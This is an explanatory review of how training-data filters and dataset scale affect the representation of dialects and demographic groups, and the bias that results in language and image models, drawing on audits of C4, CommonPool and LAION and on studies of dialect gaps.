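To build a typical quality filter, developers train a classifier to distinguish text they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores every page by how much it resembles the good text, and the filter drops pages that score below a cut-off. Pages in a variety of English that is rare in the good text may get lower scores whatever their topic, even if the developers never mention a group.

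Suppose a crawl has 1,000,000 pages, of which 10,000 come from group B. A filter removes 40% of group A's pages and 70% of group B's. That leaves 594,000 and 3,000 pages, so group B's share falls from 1% to 0.5%. If r_A and r_B are the removal rates, the filter multiplies the ratio of group B's pages to group A's by

(1 − r_B)/(1 − r_A),

which is 0.3/0.6, or one half. Three such filters in a row would reduce group B's share to about 0.13%.

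A stricter cut-off usually makes the imbalance worse. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that keeps 50% of group A's pages keeps 31% of group B's. One that keeps 10% of group A's pages keeps less than 4% of group B's.

Strict filters may also suit small models better than large ones. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) describes research in which carefully edited text such as Wikipedia helped small models, while larger ones gained more from varied web text. A developer who tunes a filter on small trial models could therefore discard pages that would have helped the larger final model.

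### Audits of text filters

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to look for African American English in 12 public collections of training text. The dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.007% to 0.18% in 11 of the collections and was 0.0009% in the other, which held strictly educational pages. The collection with the highest share had relatively little filtering, but the collections also differ in their sources.

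The C4 collection allows a more direct comparison because it exists both with and without a filter that removes pages containing any word on a block list.

| | Without the filter | With the filter | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Classified as African American English | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The filter therefore cut the share of such documents by about a third, from 0.11% to 0.08%. But the classifier was trained on tweets and was unreliable on web pages. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of African American English in fewer than half of the documents at every confidence level they examined. Among documents classified with at least 90% confidence, only 23% had these features. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The true removal rate for African American English could be higher or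 lower than 37%.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of documents in African American English and in the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so using formal reference text does not always lead to lower scores for African American English. The researchers compared average scores and did not apply cut-offs, so the results do not show how many documents the filters would remove. The documents in African American English were shorter, which could have affected some of the scores.

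Loosening a filter might not give a model better examples. Among C4 texts with features of African American English, the annotators judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents the classifier found overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues therefore suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. A developer who wants natural examples would probably have to seek them out, with the speakers' consent, rather than lower a filter's cut-off.

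### Filters for captioned images

Developers often filter captioned images with CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image and its caption into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The filter drops pairs that score too low. If CLIP learned little about some kind of person or place, it may give a correct caption a low score, and the next model will then also be trained on few examples of such people or places.

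*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audits this method on CommonPool, a large collection of captioned images from the web. The filter excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and was more likely to keep data related to Western countries. Some of the groups it excluded most were already under-represented. The researchers had to infer who was in the data, so errors in their labels could affect these results. A separate filter for sexual content failed to remove explicit material.

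CommonPool comes from *DataComp* (2023), a project for comparing ways of selecting image data. The project trained models on filtered data and tested the best ones on photographs of faces. One misclassified 20.7% of Black men and 19.3% of East Asian men as women. The project had also blurred the faces in the training images, so the filter may not have caused these errors.

### Comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B

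The best-known studies of smaller and larger web datasets compare two public collections of captioned images, LAION-400M (about 400 million pairs) and LAION-2B-en (2.3 billion). In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) used a program to detect hateful, targeted or aggressive language in samples of 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions, respectively. It flagged 0.298% of captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% from the larger one, a relative increase of about 15% but only one more flagged caption in every 2,200.

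They then compared two ready-made models of the same design, one trained on each dataset, using photographs of 597 volunteers in identical grey T-shirts. Each model assigned each photograph one of eight labels, which were "human being", four labels for animals, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The seven offensive labels came from OpenAI's own test in *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), in which CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of images of men and 9.8% of images of women.

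| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women, labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men, labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a later study, also tested smaller models and found the opposite trend in them. With the larger dataset, the rate at which the smaller models labelled men as criminals fell by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. In the large model, the rates rose by 65% and 69%. These figures seem to be percentage points, since the rate for Black men rose by 63 points in the earlier paper. The larger dataset therefore did not have a consistent effect, even on the same test.

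The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of size. LAION-400M excludes pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, but LAION-2B-en uses a cut-off of 0.28, so the datasets differ in content too. Training details such as batch size and the number of passes over the data may also have mattered. A cleaner experiment would train three models in the same way: one on LAION-400M, one on all of LAION-2B-en and one on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en. Comparing the second model with the third would show the effect of size, and comparing the first with the third would show the effect of content.

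The test is also very sensitive to small differences in similarity, because it multiplies each similarity by 100 before turning it into a probability. If a photograph's similarity to "criminal" is just 0.01 higher than to "suspicious person", "criminal" becomes 2.7 times as probable as "suspicious person". Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, wording or models could easily reverse the results, but reply that they used the standard settings and still could not avoid the harmful effect.

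A model that applies an offensive label more often than another can still have a smaller gap between groups. The large model labelled 77% of Black faces and 61% of white faces as criminal, a gap of 16 percentage points. A smaller model trained on LAION-400M had lower rates, 66% and 37%, but a gap of 29 points, and neither model would be acceptable for decisions about people.

In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP models trained on larger datasets tended to have biased impressions of faces that more closely resembled those of people. A larger dataset can help a model learn subtler prejudices as well as more useful patterns.

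### How closely models follow their data

Researchers need to know what a dataset contains to measure what a model learns from it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find people in the whole dataset and label their apparent sex and ethnicity. The software labelled 42% of about 200 million people as men, 35% as women and the rest as unclear or mixed. In images whose captions contained crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset, people labelled Black 51% more often, and people labelled Middle Eastern 206% more often. People labelled White appeared 22% less often.

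The researchers then took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each word, they compared the share of women in the matching training images with how strongly a CLIP model associated the word with women. They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, to generate pictures of each kind of person, and counted the women. In both cases, a straight line fitted to the data explained roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' associations.

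The 60% to 70% figure measures how well the data predict which words lean towards men or women, and by how much relative to other words, so balancing the images would not necessarily remove that share of the bias. If a model exaggerated every imbalance by the same factor, the line would fit perfectly even though the model had added much of the bias. The result is also a correlation, since the researchers did not train models on rebalanced data. There were too few examples of non-white people to reach a conclusion about ethnicity.

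### Balancing web data

A developer can balance the number of men and women shown in an occupation by removing images or adding new ones. If the data have 800 images of male engineers and 200 of female engineers, removing 600 images of men leaves 400 images of engineers, while keeping them all requires 600 more images of women. Balancing one word at a time may also miss indirect associations. If "engineer" often appears with "helmet", and "helmet" mostly appears with men, the model could still connect engineers with men. Girrbach and colleagues say such indirect links are a likely source of the bias that their linear fit does not explain.

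Developers can choose how much of a model's training text comes from each language. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) uses more than 100 models and 23 languages to predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training text and each language family's share of that text. Suppose a family's loss is proportional to its share raised to the power −0.1. Raising a small family's share from 5% to 10% would lower its loss by 7%. Taking those 5 points from a family with 60% would raise that family's loss by less than 1%. As with Rolf and colleagues' allocation formula, a small group can gain much more than a large one loses.

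This works only if there is enough text to add. Research that Sengupta and colleagues describe found that a model can train on the same text about four times without much loss of value, but that repeats stop helping after about 16. If African American English makes up 0.11% of a collection, including it four times would raise its share to only about 0.44%. The researchers repeated whole datasets rather than one group's text, so these limits are only a rough guide. Repetition would also give more weight to the lyrics and imitations that Deas and colleagues found.

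Developers can also change the mixture by keeping data from around the world instead of mostly Western or English data. The CommonPool audit found that the usual filter favours Western data, which is a reason to try this. But the audit examined what the filter removes, so it cannot show how much a model would gain from keeping that data.

### Whether scale helps everyone

Developers justify large web datasets with scaling laws, learning curves that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2024) argue that these laws can hide losses for some communities.

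First, an average can improve while one group's results get worse. Suppose 95% of a test comes from group A and 5% from group B. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% in group A and falls from 60% to 50% in group B, the average rises from 79% to 88%. As a system reaches more people, its developers may not know which groups to check. Diaz and Madaio compare this with models trained on many languages, which must share a limited number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Performance often drops most for the languages with little data.

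Second, reporting accuracy separately for each group would solve the first problem but may still measure the wrong thing. Communities can disagree about what makes an answer good, and a tool that suggests words may be useful for casual messages but not for professional writing. No choice of training data can satisfy two communities that want incompatible things from the same answer.

The strongest reply comes from Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, who trained 255 language models on three collections of text. They measured how the ratio of two groups' errors changes with computing power F:

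error in group B / error in group A = γ × F^Δβ.

Here γ sets the initial difference, and the sign of Δβ shows whether the ratio rises or falls as computing power grows. Most differences between academic subjects shrank as computing power grew a hundredfold. In models trained on one collection, the humanities started 29% behind science and technology and the social sciences 16% behind, but both ended within 5% without anyone adding data on the weaker subjects.

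The results for regional varieties of English were more mixed. Predictions improved for every region, but compared with American English, Canadian English caught up slightly, Singaporean English stayed about level, and Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind. Sri Lanka's relative disadvantage grew by 0.5% to 0.9% for each tenfold increase in computing power. Across ten regions, predictions tended to improve faster for those with more English speakers online when the test texts were collected, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84. This fits the idea that a group's share of the data affects how quickly its results improve, although the researchers used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of text.

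The ratio between two groups' error rates can also grow while the difference between them shrinks. If errors fall from 1.00 to 0.50 in group A and from 1.10 to 0.57 in group B, the ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.14, but the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.07. Most fairness studies define the gap as the difference, and by that measure scale has helped.

Held and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the size of the model separately. When they trained a model of fixed size on more web text of the same kind, results improved for all regions together and the regions' relative positions barely changed, so the extra text did little for relative gaps. The positions shifted when they made the model larger and kept the amount of text fixed. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that data may not be the main reason some groups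 gain less from scale.

These models were tiny by commercial standards, and the test texts came from people with at least a high-school education. Held and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, and they note that the link between this measure and usefulness is poorly understood. Their results are therefore good evidence against the claim that scale must leave some groups worse off, but they do not address the objection that groups may want different things.

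Results for other models are also mixed. In *Ticket-Bench* (2025), which tests AI agents in several languages, the largest models in two families performed more evenly across languages, but in three other families the differences between languages grew with model size. In *DialectLLM* (2026), larger models were better at recognising and producing dialects, until performance levelled off at the largest sizes. Small models tended to label conversations as a common dialect such as standard American English. They scored well on short conversations mainly because these often fit several dialects.

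### Dialect gaps in current models

Current models still do worse on some varieties of English. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models from four families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the same reasoning problems in standard American English and African American English. All four did worse in African American English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by up to 20% when researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions in other dialects. Three grammatical features explained most of the drop in several dialects. One was leaving out forms of "to be", as in "he at home". A few well-chosen examples of such features might therefore help more than a general increase in data, but this would need testing.

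Yang looked for the source of the accuracy gap at several stages, including how language models split text into short pieces. Models split African American English into slightly more pieces per word. When Yang made nine models read one character at a time, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four. How models split a question's text therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap, which suggests that the gap comes at least partly from what they learned in training.

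Yang then measured how a model's parameters would change if it trained on each text. Two versions of the same problem in different dialects led to less similar changes than two unrelated texts in standard English. Yang takes this as evidence that dialect gaps begin in pretraining. But some of the difference is expected, because the model is learning to predict words and the two versions use different words.

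Reward models may add to the problem during fine-tuning. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found these models are about 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American English and often score mainstream English higher. The penalties Yang found were less consistent and depended on the task and the model.

### Tracing a decision gap to its data

Dialect could affect a lender's decisions much as it affects answers to reasoning problems, although the tasks differ. *Dialect vs Demographics* also describes earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models produced fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a text mentioned race, but negative judgements when only the dialect suggested it. A lender that tested its model by changing the stated race on applications could miss this prejudice.

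To find out whether a web filter caused a gap in loan decisions, researchers would need to train two models on equal amounts of text from the same crawl, using a different filter for each, then fine-tune both on the same loan records and compare their errors for each group. The existing studies cover only parts of the process that leads from filtering to decisions. Deas and colleagues examined training text but not the models trained on it. Girrbach and colleagues linked data to models' associations but not to decisions, and Yang started with models that were already trained. Islev and colleagues' admissions experiment did not examine the language model's original training data.

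A lender usually can't repeat pretraining, but it can test the finished model. It could ask fluent speakers to write 200 explanations of missed payments in both standard and African American English, keeping the facts the same, and compare the model's scores. If the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, the average difference would have a standard error of about 1 point. The lender would not need to know any real applicant's race. Because only the dialect changes within each pair, a consistent difference would show that the model is responding to dialect, whichever stage of training caused it.
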